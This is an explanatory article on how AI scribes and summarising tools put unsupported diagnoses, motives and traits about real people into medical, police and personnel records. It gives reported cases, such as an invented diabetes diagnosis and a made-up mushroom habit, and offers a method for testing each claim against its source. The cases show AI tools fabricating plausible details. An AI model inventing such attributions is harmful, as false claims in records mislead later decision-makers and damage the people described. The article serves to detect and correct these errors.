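# Unsupported claims about real people in AI-written records: preventing, finding and correcting them

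## How an AI-drafted sentence enters a person's record

A record is a stored document about an identifiable person that other people later consult to make decisions, such as a medical note, social-care file, police report, credit assessment or personnel document. Until recently, people wrote these documents. Now the first draft often comes from software that uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce similar text. A worker should read the draft before approving it. Some drafts give a person a diagnosis, motive or habit that nothing in the conversation or paperwork supports. If the worker approves such a draft, the unsupported sentence enters the file and looks the same as the others.

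From here on, the source material is whatever the software works from, such as a recording, a transcript, earlier notes or data. A claim is one statement in a draft that a reader can check separately, including its degree of certainty, so "has angina" and "may have angina" are different claims. An attribution is a claim that assigns a diagnosis, motive or trait to a person. A claim is unsupported if the source material neither states nor entails it, even if it is true. The signatory is the clinician, officer or other worker who approves the draft and is responsible for it.

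### A diabetes diagnosis in London

Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who went to hospital in London with severe tonsillitis. Around the same time, his GP practice processed an incoming document with Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that suggests a summary and codes (standard labels for diagnoses and procedures) for a member of staff to approve. Annie's summary omitted the tonsillitis. Instead, it listed chest pain and shortness of breath, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", along with type 2 diabetes diagnosed late the year before and a set of medications with doses. The address on the document was "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City, with an invented postcode.

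Nolan does not report what the incoming document contained. The address looks like placeholder text from a sample letter. Perhaps the model invented everything from a letter about a sore throat, or perhaps it accurately summarised a dummy document that did not belong in this man's file. In the second case, checking the summary against its source would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in matching the document to the patient.

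The error then got through human approval. Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, told Nolan that the staff member handling the summary had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Noble called this a one-off human error at a practice that makes limited, supervised use of AI. Another NHS worker thought such errors "fairly inevitable" when the software produces summaries this inaccurate. The two explanations seem compatible, since the false text entered the file even though the reviewer had caught the error.

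The man was then invited to a diabetic eye screening, the yearly check for people with diabetes in the UK. Nolan presumes that the false summary triggered the invitation, but nobody has confirmed this. The man thought the letter was an administrative error. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked at his notes together. He then asked for his full records and found the entry, labelled "generated by Annie AI".

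### A drug habit in Australia

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let a urologist use an AI scribe, software that records a conversation and drafts a note from it. After kidney-stone surgery in March 2026, she read the letter the urologist had sent to her family doctor. According to the letter, she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms, which might explain earlier bleeding around the kidney. She had never taken them. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, retells the story from Green's interview with ABC, the Australian broadcaster. Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared that a mention of illegal drugs in an official document could harm her case.

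The false attribution offered an explanation for the bleeding, so a later doctor who believed it would have less reason to look for another cause. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, and pointed to the dictation or transcription process, but could not determine how the mushrooms got in. So this is probably an AI error, though nobody has shown at which step it arose.

### From the microphone to the file

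*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) reviews how scribes work. It describes a chain in which each stage receives only the output of the previous one, so no stage after the microphone has direct access to what happened in the room.

The process starts with an audio recording, in which a nod, a rash that the doctor looks at without comment, or an answer lost under a cough leaves no usable trace. The immediate result is an omission, but a later step can fill the gap with an unsupported claim. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 test consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question is inaudible, but the note records a definite aspirin allergy. This could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

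Speech recognition software then turns the sound into a transcript. Several wordings may fit the same audio, and the software picks a probable one. Drug names are prone to errors at this step. One of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested changed Cetraben, a skin emollient, to cetirizine, an antihistamine, apparently by mishearing it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported similar findings by Healthwatch England, which represents patients.

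The software also has to work out who is speaking. If it gets this wrong, the note keeps the words but attributes them to the wrong person. A doctor's question becomes the patient's statement, or a relative's illness becomes the patient's own. Kuhn points out that such a note still reads naturally, so nothing alerts the reader to the error. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of UK general practitioners (GPs), those who used scribes reported errors most often in consultations with several people present.

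Next, a language model turns the transcript into a draft, following instructions about format. This stage discards some earlier mistakes. In a simulated test of five platforms, cited by Kuhn, only about a fifth of transcript errors reached the note. But the model also adds errors, such as recording a symptom the patient denied as present, or a suspicion as a finding. Fox and colleagues found notes that recorded a heart tracing as done that day when the clinic had yet to arrange it, and notes of telephone consultations that included physical examinations. Outside the laboratory, one doctor in AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* had a scribe make up an entire neurological examination. Tools like Annie, which work from documents instead of audio, start at this stage.

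Someone then signs the draft. MDA National (2026), an Australian medical defence organisation, warns doctors that once a note is in the record, it counts as reviewed and approved by the clinician, whether or not the clinician checked it. A signature therefore shows who is responsible for the note, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone read it. In *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice*, Vainder (2026), a paediatrician who uses an AI scribe, describes small details in notes that nobody said in the room and that are easy to miss when the clinic is busy.

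The last steps are storing and sharing the text. Some scribes are separate from the record system, so a worker has to transfer the text. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* explains that others can fill in the health record directly and produce referral and discharge letters. Errors at this stage are mostly clerical, such as saving the wrong version, filing text under the wrong patient, or sending a letter before anyone has read it.

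### Why a language model fills the gap

When the AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested missed a name, they often filled the gap instead of leaving a blank or asking, as a person taking notes would. One note called a patient whose name was inaudible "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In another, a patient who gave his name as John Smith was described as a 32-year-old woman.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation for hallucination. The first part concerns initial training, in which a model learns what text in general looks like. This works well for anything with a pattern, such as spelling, but badly for a fact without one, such as a stranger's birthday, because each of the 364 wrong dates makes as good a sentence as the right one.

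Kalai and colleagues turn this into mathematics by way of a simpler task: given a statement, decide whether it is valid or a plausible error. Any language model can double as a judge for this task, by treating a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then prove that, roughly,

error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate in judging statements

with correction terms that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it will also write false ones. A related result gives a feel for the size of the effect: if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this first stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Clean training data would not cure this, since the proof assumes that the data contain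 no errors at all.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. Developers who tune models to do well on these tests end up with models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues write mainly about facts that a model never learned, while a scribe has a transcript to work from. Still, the inaudible name is the same sort of fact as the birthday, because nothing else in the transcript reveals it. The note format has a place for the name, and that place is nearly always filled in ordinary notes, so a name is more typical there than a blank. Extending Kalai and colleagues' argument to records is an inference, but the results from Fox and colleagues fit it well.

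Their test exaggerates one part of the problem, because the three products had no patient record to draw on, and in many clinics the record system would supply the name and sex. But a record system cannot supply what the patient said about allergies five minutes ago, so that information would still be missing in a real clinic. The researchers also did not count how often a product flagged missing information instead of filling it in.

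Plausible filler is hard to spot because it is also typical. Many genuine notes include chest pain, breathlessness, coronary disease, type 2 diabetes and a list of tablets together. Apart from the address in Health City, the London summary describes a believable patient, but not the patient whose file it went into.

### Why the sentence stays

A chatbot can produce the same false sentence, but the person who reads its answer usually asked for it, knows that it came from software, and can doubt it on the spot. The reader of a record typically was not in the room and did not ask the question, and sees a note under a colleague's name.

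Errors also spread when records are shared. Vainder retells the story of a patient's mother who asked for her own medical records because she needed to see a specialist, and found a history of breast cancer, which she had never had. The story is second-hand, but specialists ordinarily receive a patient's file, and doctors refer back to it at later visits. Each transfer leaves another copy, and correcting one copy doesn't correct the others.

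Programs also process these records, so a diagnosis code can put a person on a screening list without anyone reading the note behind it. This may be how the London invitation came about. If so, the label "generated by Annie AI" would not have helped, because no one would have read it.

An unsupported claim can also enter a record when an AI tool reuses an earlier error as source material. If the false diabetes entry had stayed in the file and another AI tool had summarised the file a year later, the new summary could have repeated the diagnosis and been faithful to its source. The claim would then have appeared to be supported, because the earlier error was part of the record. This kind of reuse is growing. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of US physicians said they used AI to summarise charts, up from 12% in 2024.

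The people described in the records are best placed to notice errors, but they seldom look. Green found one by reading a letter addressed to another doctor. The error in the London patient's record came to light because the patient happened to have a blood test the next morning.

### How common the tools are

Doctors have adopted AI drafting quickly, though figures differ on how quickly. An American Medical Association survey from January and February 2026 found that 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20%. The two groups may overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. The survey's headline figure of 81% is a poor measure of drafting because it covers all kinds of AI and includes physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered.

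Gefen reports that 40% of respondents to a November 2025 survey by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners regularly used AI scribes, compared with 22% in August 2024. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) cites one large health system where more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in over 2.5 million patient encounters within 14 months.

Two surveys give very different figures for how many British GPs use AI scribes. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 GPs and found that 40% currently used a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care* put current use at 14% of 1,003 GPs in August 2025. Growth between the two surveys may explain part of the gap, but the make-up of the samples may explain more. A third of the doctors in the Derksen survey trained other GPs, and trainers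 had about three times the odds of having used a scribe. Weighting the answers raised the 40% to 43%, so it does not close the gap. These surveys can only place current use somewhere between one in seven and two in five British GPs.

Derksen and colleagues also asked how GPs came to use the tools. Among current users, 63% had chosen a scribe on a colleague's recommendation, and only 26% named a decision by their practice. The GPs listed 34 different products. Of the current users who described their use, 9% mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as interpreting symptoms or suggesting possible diagnoses. In those consultations, a diagnosis in the draft may have come from the software, and someone reading the note later could not easily tell whether it had.

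All these surveys polled health professionals, so they give no adoption rate for social care or policing, where the same kind of software is also used. Social workers use it to write up visits and assessments. In one case, the write-up included suicidal thoughts that the client had never voiced. Some US police officers start their reports from a draft that Axon's Draft One produces from body-camera audio.

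## Deciding whether a claim about a person is supported

Since plausible filler is hard to spot in the draft itself, someone has to compare the draft with the source material, claim by claim. Take this invented account by a man called Daniel:

> I missed the clinic on the third and again on the tenth. They'd cancelled the bus both times. I take the tablets most days. My sister reckons I'm depressed. I don't know, I'm just not sleeping. On Friday I left work at two without telling anyone. Two men were fighting by the gate, so I went the other way. A police officer stopped me and asked why I'd run off. I said, "Oh yes, I'm a master criminal." I'd only walked.

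Suppose an AI tool turns this into a sentence for Daniel's medical record: "Non-compliant patient with depression."

### The support test

The reviewer first splits the sentence into claims. Here there are two, that Daniel is non-compliant and that he has depression. A single word can add a claim. "He sleeps badly because he is depressed" contains three, since "because" adds a cause, and "refused treatment" implies that someone offered it. Each claim also has to make sense alone. Nobody can check "he stopped taking it" without knowing who stopped taking what, and when.

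Next, the reviewer looks for the passage behind each claim. For depression, it is the remark about the sister and what Daniel says right after it. For non-compliance, the nearest passages are those about the missed appointments and the tablets he takes "most days". Sometimes no passage exists. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a review of the risks of AI drafting for police in England and Wales, cites a witness statement from an experimental tool at Hertfordshire Constabulary. The statement described a woman as having average height and brown hair, though nobody in the interview had mentioned her appearance.

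The third step is to compare the claim with its passage on content, speaker, time, negation and certainty. A search for matching words would find "depressed" in Daniel's account, but the opinion is his sister's and Daniel doesn't share it. A draft can also get time or negation wrong, for example by presenting an old illness as current or leaving out a "not".

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) describe a test for whether a source supports a claim in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, where "attribution" means support by a source. The evaluator puts "According to this passage" in front of the claim and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. "According to Daniel, his sister thinks he is depressed" passes, but "According to Daniel, he has depression" fails. The reader interprets the claim in its context and may draw plain inferences. In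 one of the paper's examples, a musician's date of birth and an album's release date support a claim about his age at the time, although the source never gives his age. Other inferences depend on background knowledge that not every reader has, so Rashkin and colleagues let the evaluator choose how confident the reader must be. It makes sense to set that level high for a claim that could lead to someone losing a job or missing out on treatment.

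Finally, the reviewer labels the claim:

- **Supported:** the passage states or entails it.
- **Overstated:** the passage says something weaker. Often this is overstated certainty, which turns a possibility, suspicion or report into a fact. "Has depression" belongs here.
- **Contradicted:** the passage says the opposite. "Daniel ran off" conflicts with "I'd only walked".
- **Absent:** the content appears nowhere in the source material, which makes the claim a fabrication. The woman's brown hair is an example.

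Two careful reviewers might disagree about whether to label "non-compliant" as overstated or absent, but either label should keep the word out of the record. Software that checks drafts can follow the same steps.

Doctors often change how certain an AI draft sounds, so certainty deserves particular attention. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared AI drafts with the final text in 62,811 sections of notes from University of California outpatient clinics. In the sentences that clinicians had reworded, hedging words such as "likely" or "may" appeared for the first time in 4,803 sections and disappeared from 3,135. Where the researchers could score the direction of the change, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain.

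Zhou and colleagues compared drafts with final notes, not with recordings, so we can't tell how often the drafts were wrong. An added "likely" may correct the software, reflect second thoughts or protect the doctor from a lawsuit. Their word list also counts "or" and "if" as hedges. Still, doctors seem to correct both drafts that are too certain and drafts that are too tentative, and a reviewer who only looks for missing hedges will overlook firm findings that the software has weakened.

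### Unsupported and false are different things

Suppose the draft adds that Daniel lives with his sister, and he does. The claim is true but unsupported, because he only mentions her opinion. The software guessed, and the same guess could be wrong about the next man who mentions a sister. A reviewer who accepts the claim because it happens to be true learns nothing about whether to trust the tool.

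If the signatory knows from earlier visits that Daniel lives with his sister, the sentence can stay, but the signatory is now its source and should be able to say how they know.

A supported claim can also be false. Even if the bus ran on time and Daniel overslept, "Said the bus was cancelled" is still supported, because "said" is a source tag, meaning words in a record that show who stated or observed something. Without the tag, the sentence becomes a claim about the bus, and Daniel's word alone may not be enough to support it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately take the source as given and leave its quality to a separate check, and the support test has the same limit.

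### What diagnoses, motives and traits each need

Imagine that the same account also reaches the police and Daniel's employer. Each of the three records could end up with a supported or an unsupported sentence:

| Record | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Missed two appointments; said the bus was cancelled. Reports poor sleep. | Non-compliant patient with depression. |
| Police | Daniel said he walked away from a fight by the gate. | Daniel fled to avoid the police. |
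| Personnel | Daniel said he left work at two on Friday without telling anyone. | Daniel is unreliable. |

The medical sentence contains a diagnosis. A diagnosis requires findings that meet the criteria for the condition and a qualified person who has decided that they do. Poor sleep is a symptom of depression and of many other things. Even if Daniel had listed every symptom in the manual, the software should not add a diagnosis that no clinician had made. The reviewer only has to find out whether someone qualified has diagnosed Daniel. If Daniel himself says that he has depression, the record can include this as his own report.

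"To avoid the police" is a motive, and conduct rarely supports a claim about motive because the same conduct fits so many motives. A person might leave a fight out of fear, to catch a bus, or because they don't want to be a witness. If the officer saw Daniel run, the report can include that. The reader then has two accounts of his conduct to weigh, but neither shows that he was avoiding the police.

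The best evidence of a motive is usually the person's own stated reason, recorded with a source tag because people can lie or misjudge themselves. Messages sent beforehand may also help, but an investigator who infers a motive from them should set out the evidence and record the inference under their own name. "Missed two appointments" is accurate, but if the record omits the person's explanation about the bus, readers may guess at a motive.

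"Unreliable" describes a trait. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) describes personality as enduring differences in how people think, feel and behave. One early departure on a Friday is not evidence of an enduring difference. A claim about a trait needs evidence of conduct on several occasions, preferably in different circumstances, and some idea of how other people behave in the same position. An employer with that evidence may not need the trait word. "Left without notice six times between March and May" is more useful to a later reader than "unreliable", and Daniel can dispute it date by date. "Non-compliant" in the medical sentence also partly describes a trait, although it looks like a clinical finding.

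### A rule that already works this way

US health care has long had a written standard for how well supported a diagnosis must be. After a visit, coders translate the doctor's note into standard codes for billing and statistics. The CDC, the US public health agency, publishes the official rules in *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), in effect since October 2026. Outpatient coders must not code a diagnosis that the note calls "probable", "suspected", "questionable" or a "working diagnosis". They instead code whatever is certain at that visit, such as a symptom or an abnormal test result. If Daniel's doctor notes a sleep problem and "probable depression", the coder should code only the sleep problem.

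For patients admitted to hospital, by contrast, coders code a diagnosis that is still "probable" or "suspected" at discharge as if it were established. The CDC's reason is that the tests and early treatment correspond most closely to those for the established condition. The rule is sensible for describing what the hospital did, but it is a poor standard of support for a claim about the patient, because probable pneumonia gets the same code as pneumonia. An AI tool that later summarises the codes could then report pneumonia as a fact. The guidelines are stricter for HIV, where coders code only confirmed cases.

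Even the outpatient rule protects the patient only while the word "probable" is still in the note. Coders work from the note and don't check the clinical criteria. Under the guidelines, it is sufficient that a provider, meaning a physician or other qualified practitioner who is legally accountable for the diagnosis, states that the patient has the condition. So if an AI scribe turns "probable angina" into "angina" and the doctor signs the note, the coder will correctly code angina. To prevent this, someone has to compare the draft with the recording before the coder sees it.

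The guidelines also require a documented risk or an unmet need for help at home before a coder assigns the code for problems related to living alone. A note that the patient lives alone is not enough. This is a good model for attributions in general, since a fact about someone's life doesn't by itself show that they have a problem.

### Can a language model infer personality from text?

Someone might defend "unreliable" by arguing that the model noticed something real in the way Daniel talks. Researchers have tested whether models can detect the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Usually a model reads what a person said and scores each trait, and the researchers compare its scores with the person's answers to a questionnaire. They report a correlation, r, which is 1 when both sets of scores put people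 in the same order with the same relative spacing, and 0 when there is no relationship between them.

In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) first ran a small test, giving interviews with 102 people to two versions of GPT-4o. The correlations ranged from about −0.09 to 0.2. For their larger test, the one with the definition of personality, they collected 555 interviews about recent stressful and positive events, 518 of them with usable questionnaires. Three models scored the interviews. Conscientiousness was the only trait on which any model's correlation exceeded 0.15, and the highest was 0.25.

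The models also scored single statements. They did best on "tends to be lazy", with a correlation of 0.27, but even there Meta's Llama model was wrong by an average of 2.1 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Zhu and colleagues repeated the scoring three times with GPT-4o mini and got very similar scores each time. Asking a model again is therefore a bad way to check a trait, because it may give the same wrong answer.

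Training on labelled examples helps a lot. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used the same 518 interviews in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*. When they instructed GPT-5 mini to score the traits without training it, its best correlation was 0.158. A version of GPT-4.1 mini trained on 80% of the interviews reached 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness on the rest. It still failed on openness, and its result for extraversion fell from 0.389 to 0.172 when they repeated the training. The test group had only about a hundred people, so the high figures could shift with a different sample. An ordinary drafting tool has had no such training, so 0.158 is the more relevant figure for most records.

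Other researchers report better results with models that had no special training. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) reports the most favourable results. According to the University of Michigan's summary of that work, *Say what's on your mind*, the models predicted personality at least as accurately as close family and friends. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, tested models on harmful patterns such as detachment and disinhibition. Their 108 participants each recorded about fifteen one-minute diary entries, and six models scored each entry. The averaged scores had a mean correlation with the participants' own reports of 0.42 for differences between people and 0.28 for day-to-day changes in the same person.

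The two groups of results may not conflict. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues suggest that free diaries may reveal more than interviews with set questions. The diaries also cover many days, and a claim about a trait needs that kind of evidence. A drafting tool usually has only one conversation to work from, often about a sore knee or a missed shift. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but a single conversation still won't contain fifteen days of behaviour.

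Personality disorders are a harder test because the output is a diagnosis. In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) used long life-story interviews with seven Polish speakers: three with borderline personality disorder, three with narcissistic personality disorder and one healthy volunteer. Four clinicians had confirmed each patient's diagnosis. Sixteen models processed each transcript three times, and six experienced psychiatrists and psychotherapists read each one once.

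On a combined score for diagnosis and severity, Google's Gemini Pro models got 65% and the human experts 44%. The types of error are more worrying than the scores suggest. The models recognised almost every case of borderline personality disorder, but about 27% of their borderline diagnoses were wrong. The experts missed a third of the borderline cases but made no false borderline diagnoses. For narcissistic personality disorder, the models found 3.5% of cases and the experts found a third. The models also wrote confident, elaborate justifications, while the experts were brief and cautious.

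These percentages come from seven cases, so none of them would carry over to a clinic. The most useful result may be the experts' low agreement on the diagnosis, which was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If people with an average of 18 years' experience can't agree from a transcript, the transcript probably doesn't contain enough for anyone to make the diagnosis.

None of these studies asked a model why a person did a particular thing, so they offer no evidence that models can infer motives.

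### Would a validated inference count as support?

Suppose a developer matches the best result above, and the model gives Daniel a low score for conscientiousness. Would "unreliable" then be supported?

The size of the error is one reason for doubt. When a correlation is r and people's scores have a standard deviation of SD, the typical error of a prediction is at best

SD × √(1 − r²)

A strong correlation across a group can still leave a lot of doubt about one person. In the 518 interviews, conscientiousness had a standard deviation of 1.30 points on the scale from 1 to 5. With r = 0.718, the typical error is about 0.9 points, and roughly a third of people would be further than that from their predicted score. With r = 0.42, the error is only 9% smaller than if the model had given everyone the average score. The model's own confidence may not help either, since *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*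 (2026) cites an earlier test in which ChatGPT-4's stated confidence matched its accuracy poorly.

Zhu and colleagues point out that their model's scores predict how people would describe themselves in a questionnaire, which is not the same as their personality. They warn against using such models for diagnosis or high-stakes decisions without further validation and human review.

Even if the errors shrank to almost nothing, the claim would not follow from Daniel's words alone. It would also depend on data about other people and a model trained on that data, so it would be a new test result, and the record should present it as one. "A personality model scored the interview 2.1 out of 5 for conscientiousness, with a typical error of 0.9" would be supported if the model had really produced that score, but "Daniel is unreliable" would still be unsupported. From the first version, a later reader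 can see what kind of evidence it is, and Daniel can ask for the test's error rate.

Psychologists also infer traits from what people tell them, and the experts in Drożdż and colleagues' study were not very consistent. But records accept a psychologist's conclusion partly because a named person reached it, can explain it and is answerable for it. The coding rule also relies on the provider's accountability and doesn't require coders to repeat the diagnosis. An inference that slips into a summary has no such person behind it. If a psychologist looked at a model's score, met Daniel and reached a conclusion, they could record it under their own name.

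### Hard cases

An AI drafting a record has to translate everyday speech into professional terms, and a strict test should allow this. Changing "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" is harmless because they mean the same thing, but changing "I'm just not sleeping" to "insomnia disorder" adds a diagnosis. It helps to translate the professional term back into plain words and check whether it adds anything to what was said.

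Code lists are an unreliable guide here because two terms that share a code may describe different problems. Many codes list synonyms, but codes for "other specified" conditions can group quite different ones. In the CDC's example, teeth grinding and period pain with a psychological cause share a code.

A professional opinion can be legitimate even when nothing in the recording reflects it. A doctor who notices that Daniel looks exhausted, or who decides after the visit that he may be depressed, should write that down. The same sentence in the AI draft would be unsupported because the recording doesn't contain it. When the doctor forms the opinion and adds it, the doctor is its source, and wording such as "in my opinion" or "I suspect" conveys the right level of certainty. An opinion that the software wrote and the doctor only signed is harder to judge, because only the saved draft can show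 where it came from. Whether Daniel could have such an opinion removed is a separate legal question.

Daniel was being sarcastic when he said "Oh yes, I'm a master criminal," so a draft that records "Daniel said he was a criminal" is unsupported, even though it has the right speaker and nearly the right words. Rashkin and colleagues' test works well here in principle, because it applies to the meaning in context, and hardly anyone who had read the whole exchange would agree that, according to Daniel, he is a criminal. In practice, the transcript may not show the tone that marks a joke. Calder and colleagues list misread idioms and dialect, and the loss of emotional tone, among the risks of AI drafting for the police, although they didn't test sarcasm. Quoting Daniel's reply alone would be accurate but could still harm him. If the remark has to go into the report, the draft should include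 the officer's question, the exact reply and Daniel's statement that he had only walked.

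## Judging how much harm a filed claim can do

A reviewer with forty drafts to approve can't give every claim equal attention, so it makes sense to rank claims by the harm they would do if they were wrong and check the worst ones first. For example, "lives with his sister" and "allergic to aspirin" can both fail the support test, but a patient could die if the allergy claim is wrong, while an error about the sister would probably have no effect. An error that a tool rarely makes can still deserve the most checking if it could do serious harm.

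### What makes one wrong claim worse than another

The best place to start is the decision someone could make because of the claim. A diabetes code can trigger an invitation to eye screening, which takes the person a morning. "Fled to avoid the police" can influence whether a prosecutor presses a charge. If nobody can name a decision that depends on a claim, the risk is probably low, and the reviewer might ask why the claim is in the record.

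It also matters whether anyone can undo the result, since correcting the entry may not be enough. Rebecca Green's urologist corrected the letter about psychedelic mushrooms, but if Green had already lost her compensation because of it, the new letter alone would not have restored it. Other harms, such as a night of untreated pain, can't be undone at all.

A claim can do more harm as more people read it, but what those readers already know about the person matters at least as much as their number. A doctor who has treated Daniel for ten years may ignore the word "non-compliant" in his record, but an emergency doctor who has never met him has little other information, and screening software has none.

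Finally, the harm depends partly on whether the record subject (the person the record describes) can see the entry before someone acts on it. According to *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, US clinicians have had to offer patients access to their notes since April 2021. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* that this access has to be online and free. Patients who look in time may catch an error, but they may also read something insulting about themselves. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026) warn in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* that patients who sense judgment or doubt are less likely to follow a treatment plan or share sensitive information.

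### Doubt, blame and maligning

Stigmatizing language is wording that casts doubt on, blames or demeans the person described. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, a May 2026 study from Johns Hopkins University, sort it into three kinds. Doubt suggests that a patient's account is untrue or exaggerated. Blame puts a missed treatment or a bad outcome down to the patient's own failings and leaves out the obstacles. Maligning means insulting or stereotyped description. These pairs come from their invented notes about a man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain:

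| Kind | Stigmatizing | Neutral | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" | The pain becomes something he merely asserts. |
| Blame | "poorly compliant with hydroxyurea" | "unable to get his last hydroxyurea refill" | The reason he lacks the drug disappears. |
| Maligning | "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | "about 8–10 pain crises per year" | A dependence appears, and the number of attacks disappears. |

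The last two pairs differ in fact as well as tone. If a patient says he couldn't get a refill and the AI scribe writes "poorly compliant", the support test should catch it. But if the doctor dictates "poorly compliant", the draft matches its source and the words can do the same damage. A reviewer therefore has to look for stigmatizing language separately.

Source tags can be a problem because they can also suggest doubt. *Beyond Words*, an article on teaching medical students about documentation, contrasts a patient who comes in "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The first presents the pain as fact, while the second makes it sound subjective and even suspicious. Huang and colleagues count "reportedly" as a marker of doubt.

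A tag is still necessary when accounts conflict or when someone else could check the fact, such as whether Daniel's bus ran. For pain, the patient is the only source, and "rates his pain 10 out of 10" shows that the rating is his without suggesting suspicion. It also helps to use the same verb for everyone, because readers will notice if most patients "report" and a few "claim".

### What a stigmatizing note does to its readers

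The contrast in *Beyond Words* comes from an experiment that Anna Goddu and colleagues published in 2018. They wrote two notes with the same medical information about an invented 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who arrives at an emergency department in pain. One note had neutral wording, while the other had about twenty changes based on real records from the same hospital, including irrelevant details that hinted at poverty.

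The researchers randomly gave one of the notes to each of 413 medical students and residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. On a scale of attitudes towards the patient from 7 to 35, readers of the stigmatizing note averaged 20.3 and readers of the neutral note 25.1. The residents also chose pain treatment, which the researchers scored from 2 to 7 for intensity. They averaged 4.7 after the stigmatizing note and 5.3 after the neutral one. (The original abstract gave different figures, and these are the corrected ones.)

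The 0.6-point gap is modest, and it took about twenty changes to the note to produce it. Still, the patient was equally ill in both versions. It's also worrying that 45% of those who read the stigmatizing note thought its author felt neutral or positive about him, because readers can't discount a bias they haven't noticed.

Later experiments support this, though with some weaknesses. In *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025) randomly gave 366 medical students either a stigmatizing or a neutral description of a patient in opioid withdrawal. Students who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment, but the wording explained only about 1.3% of the variation in treatment choices.

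Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024), in *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, played 169 trainees recordings of one doctor handing patients over to another. The trainees had less positive attitudes after biased handoffs than after neutral ones, with average scores of 22.9 and 25.2. After a handoff that blamed the patient, 77% correctly answered a question about her care, compared with 93% after the neutral version.

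The script's wording may partly explain the recall result. In the adult version, the trainees had to remember that a woman with diabetes could eat once her glucose fell below a certain level. The blaming handoff put this as "You can let her eat if she's bugging you", while the neutral one gave a plain instruction to order her a diet. The blaming version is ruder, but it is also a worse instruction. Contempt may do some of its harm in real handoffs by making instructions worse, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the rudeness from the effect of the worse instruction.

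For real patients, the evidence is only a correlation. The Hospitalist describes a study of more than 2,300 patients in 29 hospitals, in which nearly a quarter had at least one diagnostic error and just over 5% had stigmatizing language in their records. Patient Safety Learning's *Stigmatizing language, patient demographics, and errors in the diagnostic process* (2024) reports that the language was associated with diagnostic errors and was more common in the records of Black patients and people with unstable housing. The researchers used existing records, so a difficult case may have led to both the stigmatizing language and the diagnostic error.

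### Language models react to the same words

Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) or fibromyalgia (widespread pain that no scan or blood test can confirm). They then inserted up to 21 stigmatizing words, phrases or sentences, seven of each kind. Five versions mixed the kinds, with 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 insertions, and nine had 1, 4 or 7 insertions of a single kind. With the neutral note, this made 15 versions for each condition. They also varied details such as the patient's name, age and race in 128 ways, so each model made 1,920 decisions per condition.

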